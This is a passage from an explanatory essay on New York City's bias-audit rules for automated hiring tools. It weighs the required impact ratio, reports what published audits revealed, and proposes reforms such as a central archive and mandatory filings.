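Despite these problems, a required ratio has advantages over the other methods. It is based on what happened to real applicants, so it reflects the effects of proxies that a name-swap test misses. An ordinary employer can calculate it from a few counts, and a fixed formula leaves a vendor less room to choose a flattering measure. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that New York's rules still leave much to the auditor, including how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

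The law has also produced information that the public would not otherwise have. More than half of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected disclosed a ratio below 0.8, so employers did not publish only flattering results. Some employers also stopped using the tools. One told Wright and colleagues that it complied by not using its tools for New York jobs, and Columbia News Service reports that others gave up such tools altogether. Neither source measured how fairly these employers' recruiters choose without the software, so neither shows whether applicants benefited.

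Many of the failures come from the rules on who has to publish and in how much detail, and a city could fix those while keeping the ratio. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public archive, a ban on overwriting old audits, and coverage of more groups. A city could go further and require every employer that uses a hiring tool, including those that claim an exemption, to file ratios for each large position at the cut-off the employer actually uses. A missing audit would then be evidence of a violation. The law would need a separate requirement for candidate summaries, such as a test of how recruiters respond to them.
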